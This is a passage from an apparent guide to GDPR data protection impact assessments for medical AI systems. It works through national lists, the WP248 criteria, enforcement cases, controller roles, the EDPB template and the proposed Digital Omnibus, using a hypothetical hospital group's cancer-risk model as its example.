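The differences between countries are also smaller than they look. Poland has the most activities, with 31, and Malta and Sweden have the fewest, with 15. But ten of the activities, including large-scale processing of special categories, come from the GDPR itself and apply in all 30 countries, so a Swedish hospital with 60,000 patient records has the same duty as a Polish one. Rintamäki and colleagues treat a low number as a sign that controllers in that country have less guidance, which may be right,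 but it does not mean that fewer projects there need a DPIA.

The lists matter more for projects that Article 35(3) does not clearly cover, and some entries are easy to overlook. Germany's list, for example, requires a DPIA for anonymising special category data to pass it to third parties, unless this is done only in isolated cases. A company that collects medical records and sells statistics from them, as IQVIA did, would have to assess the anonymisation itself.

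Lists of exempt processing mostly help small practices. France's list covers health data that a professional working alone in a medical practice, pharmacy or laboratory needs to care for a patient. Spain's also covers doctors who work alone, but they may still need a DPIA if their processing significantly meets two or more entries on Spain's list of processing that requires one.

### The general test and the nine criteria

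A controller that has found no match must still decide whether its processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under Article 35(1), it must consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and in particular any use of new technologies. WP248 rev.01 sets out nine criteria for making this decision.

1. Evaluation or scoring, including profiling and prediction. One of the guidelines' own examples is a company that sells genetic tests directly to consumers to predict disease.
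2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.
3. Systematic monitoring of people.
4. Sensitive data, which include all the special categories, and other highly personal data.
5. Large-scale processing, which the four factors above help to identify.
6. Matching or combining datasets in a way that people would not reasonably expect, for example when the data come from different controllers.
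7. Data about vulnerable people, meaning those who cannot easily refuse or object because the controller has more power than they do. The guidelines include patients.
8. Innovative use of technology, or new technological or organisational solutions.
9. Processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract.

The Working Party's rule of thumb is that a controller should carry out a DPIA if its processing meets two criteria, though one can be enough if the risk is serious. A controller whose processing meets two or more may still conclude that a high risk is unlikely, but it must then document its reasons and include the views of its data protection officer (the person who advises the organisation on data protection), if it has one.

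The two-criteria rule of thumb is not very selective in medicine. Any processing of patient records meets two criteria because it involves sensitive data and vulnerable people, and an AI tool will often add a third. The guidelines give the example of an individual physician who processes patients' data, which meets two criteria but does not require a DPIA, citing recital 91. They do expect a DPIA for a hospital's information system, which meets the same two criteria and also operates on a large scale. So a health project's size and what it does with the data matter more in practice than whether it meets two criteria.

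A controller should apply the criteria to the project without assuming that its safeguards will work. The DPIA is meant to check whether safeguards such as encryption and coded records have made the risk low, even if the developer already believes they have. If developers could rely on untested safeguards when deciding whether a DPIA is required, those most confident in their safeguards would never have to carry one out.

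### The exemption for processing that a law has already assessed

Article 35(10) contains an exemption that mainly concerns public bodies. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- the controller processes the data to comply with a legal obligation, or to perform a task in the public interest or under official authority
- the legal basis is EU law or the law of the member state that applies to the controller
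- that law regulates the specific processing operation or set of operations
- the legislature already carried out a DPIA as part of a general impact assessment when it adopted the law

Even then, the member state can require a fresh DPIA before the processing starts.

A statute that creates a national cancer register and specifies what it contains and who may use it could meet these conditions, if someone assessed the data protection risks during the legislative process. A general duty to provide good hospital care would not meet them, because it does not regulate any particular use of data. The hospital group cannot use the exemption unless a law describes a prediction model like its own, and the legislature is unlikely to have assessed how much such a model might leak about the patients in its training data.

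### The Friuli decisions

In three decisions of 15 December 2022, Italy's Garante fined three public health authorities in the region of Friuli Venezia Giulia 55,000 euros each. The authorities had used algorithms and data already in their own databases to classify patients by their risk of complications from COVID-19, so that they could identify patients who might need help and find them suitable tests and treatment in good time. The Garante investigated after a doctor alerted it.

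The Garante found that the authorities had no adequate legal basis for the classification and had not given patients all the necessary information, particularly about its purposes and methods. They had also not carried out a DPIA beforehand. Besides imposing the fines, the Garante ordered them to delete the data the classification had produced.

The Garante distinguished ordinary care from profiling that predicts how an individual patient's health will develop. In its view, a public health service needs a specific legal basis and appropriate safeguards for patients to do such profiling. The authorities had a reasonable case, since they already held the records lawfully, were responsible for caring for these patients, and were acting in a pandemic. But without a specific legal basis, they also could not rely on the exemption in Article 35(10), and Article 35 has no exception for emergencies.

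Under the tests above, the authorities clearly needed to carry out a DPIA. They scored patients, who count as vulnerable people, and used health data from databases that serve whole areas of the region. An assessment would have required them to state their legal basis in writing before they started, which might have exposed the more fundamental problem.

The hospital group, too, will run a model on patients' records to find people who might benefit from care they have not asked for. It therefore cannot assume that the legal basis for treating a patient also covers scoring that patient for cancer risk.

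### Five systems screened

The table applies the tests to the hospital group's model and to four other systems. The numbers for those four are assumptions, chosen to represent a typical case. The third column lists only the criteria that each system clearly meets.

| System | Article 35(3) | WP248 criteria clearly met | DPIA required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group's cancer-risk model: 60,000 training records, 25,000 new patients a year | (b), and probably (a) | Scoring, sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people, innovative technology | Yes |
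| Radiology tool that moves urgent scans up the queue: 40,000 patients a year | (b), and possibly (a) | Scoring, sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people, innovative technology | Yes |
| Lone doctor's tool that records and transcribes consultations: 2,000 patients | None | Sensitive data, vulnerable people, innovative technology | Debatable |
| Consumer app that predicts disease from a DNA sample: 30,000 customers | (b) | Scoring, sensitive data, large scale | Yes |
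| Chatbot that suggests causes for symptoms: 200,000 users | (b), if the operator receives the messages | Scoring, sensitive data, large scale, innovative technology | Usually |

For the hospital group, the only doubt is whether additional criteria apply. A low score may keep a patient out of closer screening, which could count as an automated decision or as a barrier to a service. Linking genomes with medical records may count as combining datasets if patients gave their samples for a different purpose. Neither point changes the result, but the group should note both now because each describes a harm that the assessment will have to cover.

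Article 35(3)(b) applies to the radiology tool even if Article 35(3)(a) does not. The supplier might object to using Article 35(3)(a) because the tool only changes the order in which doctors read the scans, and a radiologist still reads every one. That objection is fair, at least where the delays are short, but a wait of a few hours could seriously harm a patient with bleeding in the brain. The hospital might already have a DPIA for its image archive. Article 35(1) allows one assessment to cover similar operations that present similar high risks, but an assessment of an archive is unlikely to cover what happens when software puts an urgent scan at the bottom of the list.

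The transcription tool is the hardest of the five to decide. Under Recital 91, a single physician's processing of data on 2,000 patients is not large-scale, which weighs against requiring a DPIA. But the recital was written with ordinary patient files in mind, and this tool records everything a patient says and may send the recording to a supplier's servers. It also meets three criteria, one more than the physician in the guidelines' example. In France, the doctor could rely on the exemption list if the recording is necessary for the patient's care, which is debatable because doctors can take notes instead. In Spain, the same doctor would probably need a DPIA because of the sensitive data, the vulnerable patients and the new technology.

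A short DPIA is the safer choice for this doctor, and the supplier can provide much of the technical information. The supplier more clearly needs its own DPIA if it keeps recordings from thousands of practices to improve its product. It decides on that purpose itself, which makes it a controller for that processing. It also processes health data on a large scale and cannot rely on the exemption for individual physicians.

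The genetic app would need a DPIA even if it had only 300 customers, because it scores people, uses sensitive data and closely resembles the example in the guidelines. A start-up should judge scale by the number of customers it plans to have, since it must complete the assessment before the first sample arrives. Whether the app's customers are vulnerable is debatable. They chose to buy the test, but many may not understand what it could reveal about their relatives.

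Whether the symptom chatbot requires an assessment depends on where the messages go. If the software runs entirely on a user's phone and the operator receives nothing, the operator may not be processing personal data. If the messages reach the operator's servers with an account name or device identifier, the operator holds health data under the broad reading in *Lindenapotheke*, even when a user is asking about somebody else's symptoms. A private operator in Germany would also match the entry for AI that steers interaction with people. The same reasoning could apply to a general-purpose chatbot that many people ask about their health, even if its operator never set out to collect health data, since Article 35(3)(b) does not require that intention.

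### The Digital Omnibus and the plan for EU-wide lists

A controller that works in several EU countries may currently have to compare several lists. The European Commission proposed replacing them in the Digital Omnibus, a bill of November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* sets the Commission's wording beside the current text. The EDPB would draft one EU-wide list of processing that requires a DPIA and one of processing that does not, along with a common template and method. It would have nine months to do this from the date the new rules start to apply. The Commission would then review the drafts, change them where necessary and adopt them in an implementing act, which is a binding measure that puts an existing law into effect. The lists, template and method would be reviewed at least every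 three years.

National authorities can currently choose whether to publish a list of exempt processing, but the proposal would make such a list compulsory at EU level. Of the people in the table, the doctor with the transcription tool could benefit most. The proposal would replace only paragraphs 4 to 6 of Article 35 and add provisions on timing and review, leaving the general test and the three cases in Article 35(3) unchanged. The hospital group would still need a DPIA.

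Few participants in the debate object to common lists. The disagreement is about who should make the final decision on them. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, supports harmonisation but argues that the Commission's involvement could politicise technical judgements about risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the common lists, template and method in a joint opinion of February 2026, but were concerned about the Commission's power to modify them.

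There is some justification for the Commission's role, because an implementing act would bind controllers in every member state and a committee of national representatives would vote on it first. The objection to this role is stronger where the Commission could rewrite the content, because it could then remove a type of processing that the independent regulators consider dangerous.

The member states moved towards the regulators' position. Under the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, the EDPB would establish and publish the lists, template and method itself. The Commission could adopt the template in an implementing act, but only as the EDPB had written it. National lists would remain valid until the EDPB published the common ones. Controllers and processors would also have to pay particular attention to the lists when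 building data protection into their systems.

The member states' ambassadors settled the Council's position only on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that they had examined a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and that the text then went through further technical talks. One late change to the GDPR part requires the Commission to report on whether the obligations on small companies are proportionate. Two press summaries of the agreed position, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), do not mention DPIAs. Anyone planning around the June wording should therefore check it against the October mandate, document 14756/26.

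Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own, and negotiations between the two cannot start until Parliament adopts one. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb graded them in its *Ranking* (2026), and Rijo reports that it rated 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, as weakening privacy. *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes a pause in Parliament's negotiations to disagreements within the EPP.

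In March 2026, the heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's June draft. The Digital Omnibus is very unlikely to meet that deadline. Even if the new rules began to apply on 1 July 2027, which would be quick, the EDPB would have until 1 April 2028 to produce the lists. A hospital or company that starts a project before then should use its national authority's current list.

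## Settle who carries it out, at what stage, and when it is redone

Article 35 GDPR places the duty to carry out a DPIA on the controller, because the controller decides what the processing is for and can change or stop it. A supplier often understands a model better than the hospital that buys it, but a supplier that only follows instructions has no power to remove a data field or cancel the project. The hospital may pay the supplier or a consultant to draft the assessment but remains answerable for it. Under the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a responsible official such as the managing director must formally approve the finished document.

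### Hospital, supplier or both

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), the controller decides the essential means of processing, such as which data to use, about whom and for how long, while a processor may settle practical matters such as the choice of software. The CNIL's *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, however, counts hardware, software and security among the essential means. The EDPB's version is easier to apply to hospitals, which usually buy software because they cannot design it themselves.

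According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopted guidance*, the CNIL's June 2025 guidance bases the parties' roles on who actually makes the decisions. Calling the supplier a processor in the contract therefore does not settle its role.

In Case C-683/21, decided on 5 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a body that commissions an app and helps determine its purposes and means can be a controller even if it processes no data itself, unless it expressly objected before the app became available to the public. The case concerned Lithuania's National Public Health Centre, which in 2020 chose a company to build a COVID-19 monitoring app and helped decide what the app would ask, but never signed a contract because the funding fell through. About 3,800 people used the app. The Lithuanian supervisory authority fined the centre 12,000 euros and the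 company 3,000 euros as joint controllers for infringing Article 35 and other provisions of the GDPR.

For the hospital group's cancer model, the answer may differ between training, use and later improvement.

During training, the group and the supplier are probably joint controllers if they chose the aim, the patients and the variables together, especially if the supplier plans to sell the result. The CNIL gives the similar example of university hospitals that agree on a shared method for training an imaging model on their separate records. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines on the Concepts of Controller and Processor* similarly explains that a doctor who helps design a clinical trial protocol is a joint controller with the sponsor, while one who only follows it is a processor. A supplier that builds the model to the group's specification and keeps nothing for its own purposes is also a processor.

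Once the model is in use, the hospitals decide whether to score their patients and what to do with the scores. The hospital is the controller in most such cases, according to *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from the CNIL and France's health quality authority. A supplier that hosts the software for the hospital is then its processor.

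The cancer model's supplier may also want to keep the records of the 25,000 new patients a year to improve its product. Renner and colleagues treat this as separate processing that needs the hospital's written agreement in advance, and recommend that the contract list the exact purposes. The supplier would then need its own DPIA as a controller, like the supplier of the transcription tool. A care provider can also be a company's processor, as family doctors would be for IQVIA under the Italian order.

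Joint controllers need an arrangement under Article 26 that divides the GDPR's duties between them, and patients can exercise their rights against either one. A supplier cannot avoid joint control by never looking at the records, because the Court of Justice held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) that joint controllers need not all have access to the data. The DPIA should state which tasks the group and the supplier are each responsible for. For example, the supplier could test whether the model leaks training data, and the group could inform patients.

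### What a supplier must contribute

Under Article 28 GDPR, the contract with a processor must require the processor to help the controller with its DPIA, taking into account the nature of the processing and the information the processor has. The processor must also supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance with Article 28 and allow audits. Convention 108+ goes further and requires processors, where applicable, to examine the impact of the processing themselves.

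A hospital should secure this help before it signs, while it still has some bargaining power. Renner and colleagues recommend asking for a description of the training data, the model's performance and known biases, the patients on whom the supplier validated it, and the full route the data take, including any outside services the software calls. They advise against signing if that route is unclear. They also point out that hospitals can acquire AI without buying it separately, for instance as a module in an ultrasound machine, so tenders should require suppliers to declare any AI component. Otherwise a hospital could start processing data without realising that it needed an assessment.

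Suppliers often offer a finished assessment, and a hospital may reuse parts of it. The CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024) allows a supplier to provide a model DPIA, but the hospital, as controller for the use of the system, must still carry out its own. The hospital can usually reuse the supplier's description of the architecture and results from simulated attacks, but not its statements about legal basis, staff access and the benefit to patients, because these depend on the hospital. Accuracy measured on patients in Munich is also weak evidence of accuracy at a hospital in rural Portugal.

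### One assessment or several

One assessment can cover similar operations, so the hospital group can assess its three hospitals together if they use the same model in the same way. If one hospital gave its receptionists access to the scores, or sent patients their results by text message with no appointment, it would need its own analysis of that difference. If the hospitals are separate legal bodies, each is a controller and should approve the shared document itself.

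Whether training and use can share an assessment depends mainly on how much the developer knows about the eventual use. The CNIL distinguishes these situations:

- A developer that already knows how it will use the system, and will be the controller for that use, should carry out one general DPIA for both phases.
- A developer that knows the intended use but will not be the controller for it assesses the development, and may give its customers a template for their own assessments.
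- A developer that does not yet know the use can assess only the development. The later controller must then check whether the use requires a DPIA.

The hospital group knows from the start what the model is for, so one DPIA can cover both training and use. It should still assess them separately, because patients whose data trains the model mainly risk a data leak, while patients the model later scores mainly risk a wrong score. The supplier shares responsibility for the training assessment if it is a joint controller. The supplier cannot reuse the assessment of the model's use to cover a hospital elsewhere that later buys the model.

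The group should complete the assessment before it extracts the first training record, even if some details of the use are still uncertain, and update it before the model scores its first patient. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which the regulator tries to have companies identify serious risks before their AI products reach the market, but waiting until launch to do the assessment would be too late, because a model's developer may have been processing patient records for years by then. A pilot on real records also counts as processing, since the Court held in the Lithuanian case that using personal data to test an IT system is processing unless the data are anonymous or fictitious.

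### An assessment begun too late: the Royal Free and DeepMind

On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust in London agreed to have DeepMind, Google's AI company, process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The aim was to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula and used no machine learning, although people now cite the case mostly in discussions of medical AI. The Council of Europe's guide calls the records pseudonymised, but Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* reports that they contained identifiable information on people treated over the previous five years.

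The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. The trust's failings included not adequately telling patients about the test, according to the announcement reproduced in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). Health Data Management's *Google's DeepMind violated UK law in use of patient data* quotes Denham's view that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way. She was also not persuaded that a safety test needed 1.6 million records.

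The trust carried out a privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had received patient data. In advice to other hospitals published with the ruling, Denham criticised the delay. It was not itself an offence, because the 1998 Act did not require such an assessment, but it would be an infringement under Article 35 GDPR. If the trust had done the assessment before the transfer, it would have had to consider why the test needed so many records and what patients had been told, while it could still have sent fewer records or fictitious ones.

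The Commissioner did not fine the trust, as Allen & Overy's *UK ICO investigation into the Royal Free’s use of patient data* notes. Instead, the trust had to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, show how it would respect its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters did the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at that time was lawful. The Commissioner closed the matter in 2019. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but the High Court dismissed the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024.

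DeepMind faced no sanction. IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* reports that an independent review cleared the company because it had acted as a processor. That conclusion is questionable because DeepMind was developing a product it hoped to offer to other hospitals. Either way, the trust was legally responsible for a project in which DeepMind had most of the technical knowledge.

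### The data protection officer

Article 35(2) requires the controller to seek advice on the assessment from its data protection officer (DPO), if it has one. Most hospitals must have one, because Article 37 requires public bodies and organisations whose core activities include processing health data on a large scale to appoint a DPO. The DPO also monitors how the controller carries out the assessment, but does not decide whether the project goes ahead.

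Many hospitals have the DPO write the whole assessment. CEDPO, a confederation of DPO associations, warns against this in its *Public consultation response* (2026) to the EDPB and wants the new template to separate the two roles more clearly. A DPO who writes the assessment later checks their own work. The clinicians and engineers who know why the model needs a particular field may also never have to explain it.

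The DPO must also be free of conflicts of interest. *Data Protection Impact Assessment Case Study for a Research Project* (Gültekin Várkonyi and Gradišek, 2020) works through a DPIA for an invented study of 200 patients and suggests that the DPO could come from the project team. That advice is risky because the Court of Justice held in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) that a DPO may not have other duties that involve deciding the purposes and means of processing. This would rule out the person leading the hospital group's cancer project.

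The template has one field for the DPO's advice and another for what the controller did about it. If the group's DPO recommends leaving out postcodes and the data scientists keep them, the reason should appear in the second field. The advice is most useful before the group has chosen its data, and Renner and colleagues recommend involving the DPO as early as possible.

### Patients' views

Under Article 35(9), the controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. A hospital may therefore be able to skip this step, but the EDPB expects it to explain why. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, obtaining patients' consent, the most common shortcut, does not count as seeking their views, and a controller that decides against those views should record its reasons.

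It is hard to say how often consultation changes a health AI project, partly because, as Gültekin Várkonyi and Gradišek observe, controllers seldom publish their DPIAs. Two British examples are close to an Article 35(9) consultation, although neither was strictly one.

In 2019, the UK's Information Commissioner and health researchers in Manchester convened two citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, to consider how far AI decisions need explaining. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, the jurors preferred a more accurate system to one whose decisions could be explained. Explanations mattered more to them in recruitment and criminal justice. The Commissioner drew on these results in its guidance, where it tells organisations to fit the explanation to the setting.

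In the other example, NHS Digital heard from patients only after its plans were public. In May 2021, it announced that from July it would collect family doctors' records from across England for planning and research. Doctors and privacy groups objected, and more than a million people opted out. The government postponed the start and then dropped the date. It promised that patients who opted out later could have their data deleted, and that researchers would use the records only inside a secure system. NHS Digital could have offered both from the start if it had asked patients before announcing the plans.

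The hospital group could start with the patient representatives already on its committees. Renner and colleagues recommend including such representatives on a large hospital's AI committee. The group could also approach a hereditary cancer charity, but the charity's members often already know that they carry a variant, and their views may differ from those of someone who came in with a broken wrist and received a cancer score. To cover that gap, the group could hold a few meetings with ordinary patients while it can still change the design. It should ask them concrete questions, such as whether they want to hear about a low score and whether the supplier may keep their records.

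### When to reopen the assessment

Article 35(11) GDPR requires the controller to review whether the processing still matches the DPIA where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. It sets no fixed interval. A yearly check is a sensible minimum for a model in daily use, but some events should reopen the assessment immediately.

| Event | Example in the hospital group | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
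| Retraining | After three years, the group adds the 75,000 patients it has scored to the original 60,000 | Legal basis, information to the added patients, leaks from the new version |
| New data source | The group adds pharmacy records | Whether the model needs them and whether patients would expect the link |
| New patient group | A children's clinic starts using the model | Accuracy for children, and who decides on their behalf |
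| New purpose | A drug company wants to use the scores to recruit for a trial | Legal basis and roles, probably in a separate DPIA |
| Falling accuracy | The model misses more patients with a high-risk variant | Harm from missed scans, and whether to suspend the model |

Retraining takes the group back to the development phase. The CNIL's *Summary of contributions* (2024) treats fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on new data, as comparable to development. In a webinar, the CNIL (2024) did the same for systems that keep learning from data collected in use. The 75,000 patients gave their data for care, so the group cannot assume that its original reasons for using the training records also cover this data. But changing the colour of an on-screen warning needs at most a line in the version log.

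Falling accuracy is the hardest of these events to notice. Suppose that 250 of the 25,000 patients scored each year carry a high-risk variant, and that the model at first detects 90 per cent of them and misses 25. If it later detects only 80 per cent, it misses 50. But if the number of false alarms stays the same, its overall accuracy falls by just 0.1 percentage points, so a dashboard that shows only overall accuracy would give almost no warning.

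Renner and colleagues recommend regular audits of the cases a system misses. The group would need to test many patients to detect a decline this way. If about 24,000 patients receive low scores, genetic tests on a random 1,000 of them would find, on average, one carrier before the decline and two after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The group should therefore also watch for indirect signs, such as a shift in the share of patients who score high, data fields that suddenly arrive empty, or cancers in patients with low scores. Before the model goes into use, the group should record in the DPIA which changes will trigger a review and who has the authority to switch the model off.

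## Describe the processing and test whether it is necessary

Article 35(7) GDPR requires every DPIA to contain a systematic description of the processing, an assessment of its necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures planned to address those risks. The description and the necessity test come first because a hospital that does not need the data has no good reason to expose patients to even a small risk. The law prescribes no format (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*), but most controllers use a template, and the EDPB's is likely to become the usual one in Europe.

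### The EDPB's template

The EDPB unanimously adopted its draft, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), on 10 March 2026, five weeks before publishing it. According to the EDPB's minutes (2026), national authorities may keep their own methods and software if these can work with the final template. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, the EDPB was reviewing the comments from the public consultation before adopting a final version. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so a hospital starting a DPIA now has only the draft.

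| Part | What the controller records | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Overview | Controllers, processors, dates, reasons for the DPIA, what it leaves out | Mostly good practice |
| 1. Description | Data, purposes, later uses, scale, each stage from collection to deletion, equipment and software | Article 35(7)(a) |
| 2. Analysis | Legal grounds, the need for each data item, retention, data quality, compliance measures | Article 35(7)(b) and (d) |
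| 3. Necessity and proportionality | Harm that occurs even when everything works, alternatives, benefits against harm | Article 35(7)(b) and (c) |
| 4. Risk | Accidents and attacks, risk ratings, extra measures | Article 35(7)(c) and (d) |
| 5. Involvement | The data protection officer's advice, patients' views | Article 35(2) and (9) |
| 6. Decision | Abandon, consult the authority, proceed, or proceed on conditions | Partly Article 36 |

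Part 2 is the most laborious. For each item of data, the controller states why it needs the item, who receives it and how long they keep it. A hospital group that wants postcodes, for example, has to write a row justifying them. The controller also marks each compliance measure as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The EDPB's explainer reserves "implemented" for measures that operate in the live system, with evidence that they work.

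Part 3 covers harm that occurs when the system works as designed, such as the 25 carriers a year whom the hospital group's model would miss, while part 4 covers incidents such as a stolen laptop. CEDPO (2026) doubts that business teams will understand this split, and finds it odd that part 3 covers harm before necessity. The order is defensible because choosing the least intrusive option requires knowing how each option affects patients.

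Industry groups mainly object to the template's length and to the pressure to use it. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents makers of medical devices and diagnostics, fears that authorities will discount assessments in any other format. EBF (2026), the European banking federation, points to the authorities' plan to align their own templates with this one. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) argues that the template goes beyond Article 35(7) by making controllers repeat the contents of records and contracts that the GDPR already requires. Letting controllers refer to those documents instead would resolve much of Bitkom's complaint.

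Bitkom also wants to delete the field on data quality, which it considers not directly relevant to the GDPR. This would be a mistake for medical AI, because accuracy is a GDPR principle and errors in the training data can determine which patients a model misses.

In their *Response to the Public Consultation of the European Data Protection Board* (2026), the data protection officers of six EU bodies, including the European Medicines Agency, asked for the draft template to include set questions about which alternatives the controller considered and why it rejected them. MedTech Europe wanted a lighter template, but it also asked for worked examples and complained that the draft offers little practical guidance on special categories of data.

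### Describing an AI system

The template has no section on AI. Its explainer mentions "APIs and models" only in a list of assets, alongside servers and scanners, and CEDPO has asked for a short prompt on AI. A Catalan template, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, gives the description of the AI system about five of its 64 pages. (FRIA stands for fundamental rights impact assessment, which the EU's AI Act requires of some users of high-risk AI.)

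Until the EDPB adds something similar, a hospital can attach its own table. The hospital group's table might look like this, with assumed details.

| Item | Hospital group's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Records from the three hospitals, genomes from their genetics clinics | Clinic patients are not typical of all patients |
| Labels | A laboratory finding for the 12,000 patients with genomes; cancer at a young age for the other 48,000 | The second label is a guess |
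| Training and validation | Repeated training on most patients and testing on the rest, with relatives kept in the same group | Relatives on both sides make the model look better than it is |
| Live data | The medical record, plus genetic data for the few who have them | Records may differ from those used in training |
| Model type | Neural network | Affects leakage and how well anyone can explain a score |
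| Output | A probability; the highest 4 per cent count as high | About 1,000 high scores a year |
| Who acts | A doctor reviews high scores; nobody reviews low ones | Determines whether a person makes the decision |
| Retention | Training copy until a new version replaces the model; scores as long as the medical record | Each period needs a starting point |
| Transfers | Hosting in the EU, support engineers in the United States | Remote access can count as a transfer |

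Labels, the answers a model learns from, need particular care. A healthy 35-year-old woman who carries a BRCA1 variant but has never had a genetic test enters the training data as a negative example. If the data include many such women, the model learns to miss carriers like them. Laboratories also reclassify variants as knowledge improves, so the description should give the date of the classification.

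If engineers outside the European Economic Area can open patient files remotely, this may count as an international transfer even if the files stay on a server in the EU. Hospitals often overlook this because suppliers advertise their systems as "hosted in the EU".

### Two legal grounds for each purpose

Processing health or genetic data requires both a legal basis under Article 6(1) GDPR and an exception under Article 9(2). The template covers the legal basis for each purpose separately, which is useful because the hospital group trains a model for one purpose and scores patients for another.

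| Exception in Article 9(2) | Usual basis in Article 6(1) | Where it could fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Explicit consent | (a) Consent | Scoring new patients | Patients must be free to refuse and withdraw |
| (h) Care, including preventive medicine | (e) Public task, or (f) legitimate interests for a private hospital | Scoring new patients | National law may not cover prediction |
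| (i) Public health | (e) Public task | A national screening programme | Needs a law with specific safeguards |
| (j) Scientific research | (e) Public task, or (f) legitimate interests | Training | Needs a law, and does not cover later sales |

Consent is poorly suited to the training data. If the group could reach 70 per cent of its 60,000 past patients and 60 per cent of those agreed, it would have only 25,200 records, and people who answer letters from hospitals may differ from those who do not. Asking the 25,000 new patients each year is more practical, provided that refusing does not affect their ordinary care. This consent is separate from consent to treatment.

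The care exception expressly mentions preventive medicine and diagnosis, but it requires a basis in EU or national law or a contract with a health professional. It fits scoring a patient who may benefit from the result. It fits training less well, because most of the 60,000 will not benefit from the model. The Italian authority's Friuli decisions show that even scoring can be unlawful if no specific law allows predictive profiling of patients.

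Research is the most likely exception to cover training. Arga e Lima (2025), in *AI and healthcare*, argues that training a medical model can count as research if the work is systematic and transparent and adds to knowledge. The research must also use only strictly necessary data, with suitable safeguards. In support, Arga e Lima cites a Hamburg court that treated the collection of AI training data as research in a copyright case. The analogy is weak because copyright law protects authors and publishers, who have less to fear from a researcher than patients do. Arga e Lima also does not extend the research exception to later commercial exploitation of a model, so the supplier would need another exception if selling the model to other hospitals involves processing personal data.

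The EDPB's draft guidelines on scientific research, adopted in April 2026, help in part. According to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research*, work that meets six factors is presumed to be research, and reusing data for research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which a hospital collected them. But compatibility does not supply a legal basis, as DLA Piper's *EDPB guidelines on scientific research* (2026) points out. If the hospital relied on consent or a legal obligation, that basis may not carry over, according to Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research*, which adds that keeping data for unspecified future research is not justified.

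National conditions under Article 9(4) GDPR can change the assessment. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* notes that the draft guidelines do not cover national rules on genetic and health data. Ireland's Health Research Regulations treat consent as a safeguard for patients, as HRDPN points out in its comments on the guidelines. An Irish hospital may therefore need patients' consent, or an official declaration that consent is not required, even if it relies on another legal basis. German law requires express consent for a genetic examination and allows only specially qualified doctors to carry out predictive examinations.

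A project with both grounds may still be unlawful under other legislation. *Comments on the EDPB DPIA Template*, an unsigned submission to the EDPB, asks for a separate field for such laws and gives the example of insurance law that excludes genetic data. For hospitals, the obvious example is medical confidentiality. A separate field is sensible because a controller that treats a legal prohibition as one more risk to reduce may try to argue that the project's benefits outweigh it.

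If the hospitals are public, the group's best legal grounds are probably public task and research for training, and public task and care for scoring. Both pairs depend on national law. If no law covers predictive scoring, the group should ask each new patient for explicit consent.

### The proposed AI exception in Article 9

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate, would add an exception to Article 9(2) for developing and operating AI. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data. If they collected some anyway, they would have to remove it. Where removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, they would have to keep the data from affecting outputs or reaching third parties.

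A hospital could use this exception for a model that plans staffing for operating theatres, if the staff rotas it was trained on accidentally included a few diagnoses. The cancer model could not meet even the first condition, because it needs health data to work. A recital in the proposal states that where sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, the controller must rely on one of the existing exceptions.

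In its article *AI*, the privacy group noyb accuses member states of "creating massive loopholes for AI" with the position they agreed in October 2026. That criticism may well be right for chatbots trained on web text, where people discuss their illnesses, but it gives the developer of a medical model no reason to expect an easier route.

### Could less data do the job?

In the template, the controller states, with evidence, whether the processing works and whether it is the least intrusive way to achieve the purpose. The template sets no threshold for how much worse a less intrusive option must perform before the controller can reject it. d.pia.lab, a research group in Brussels, asked the EDPB for more practical criteria on this point.

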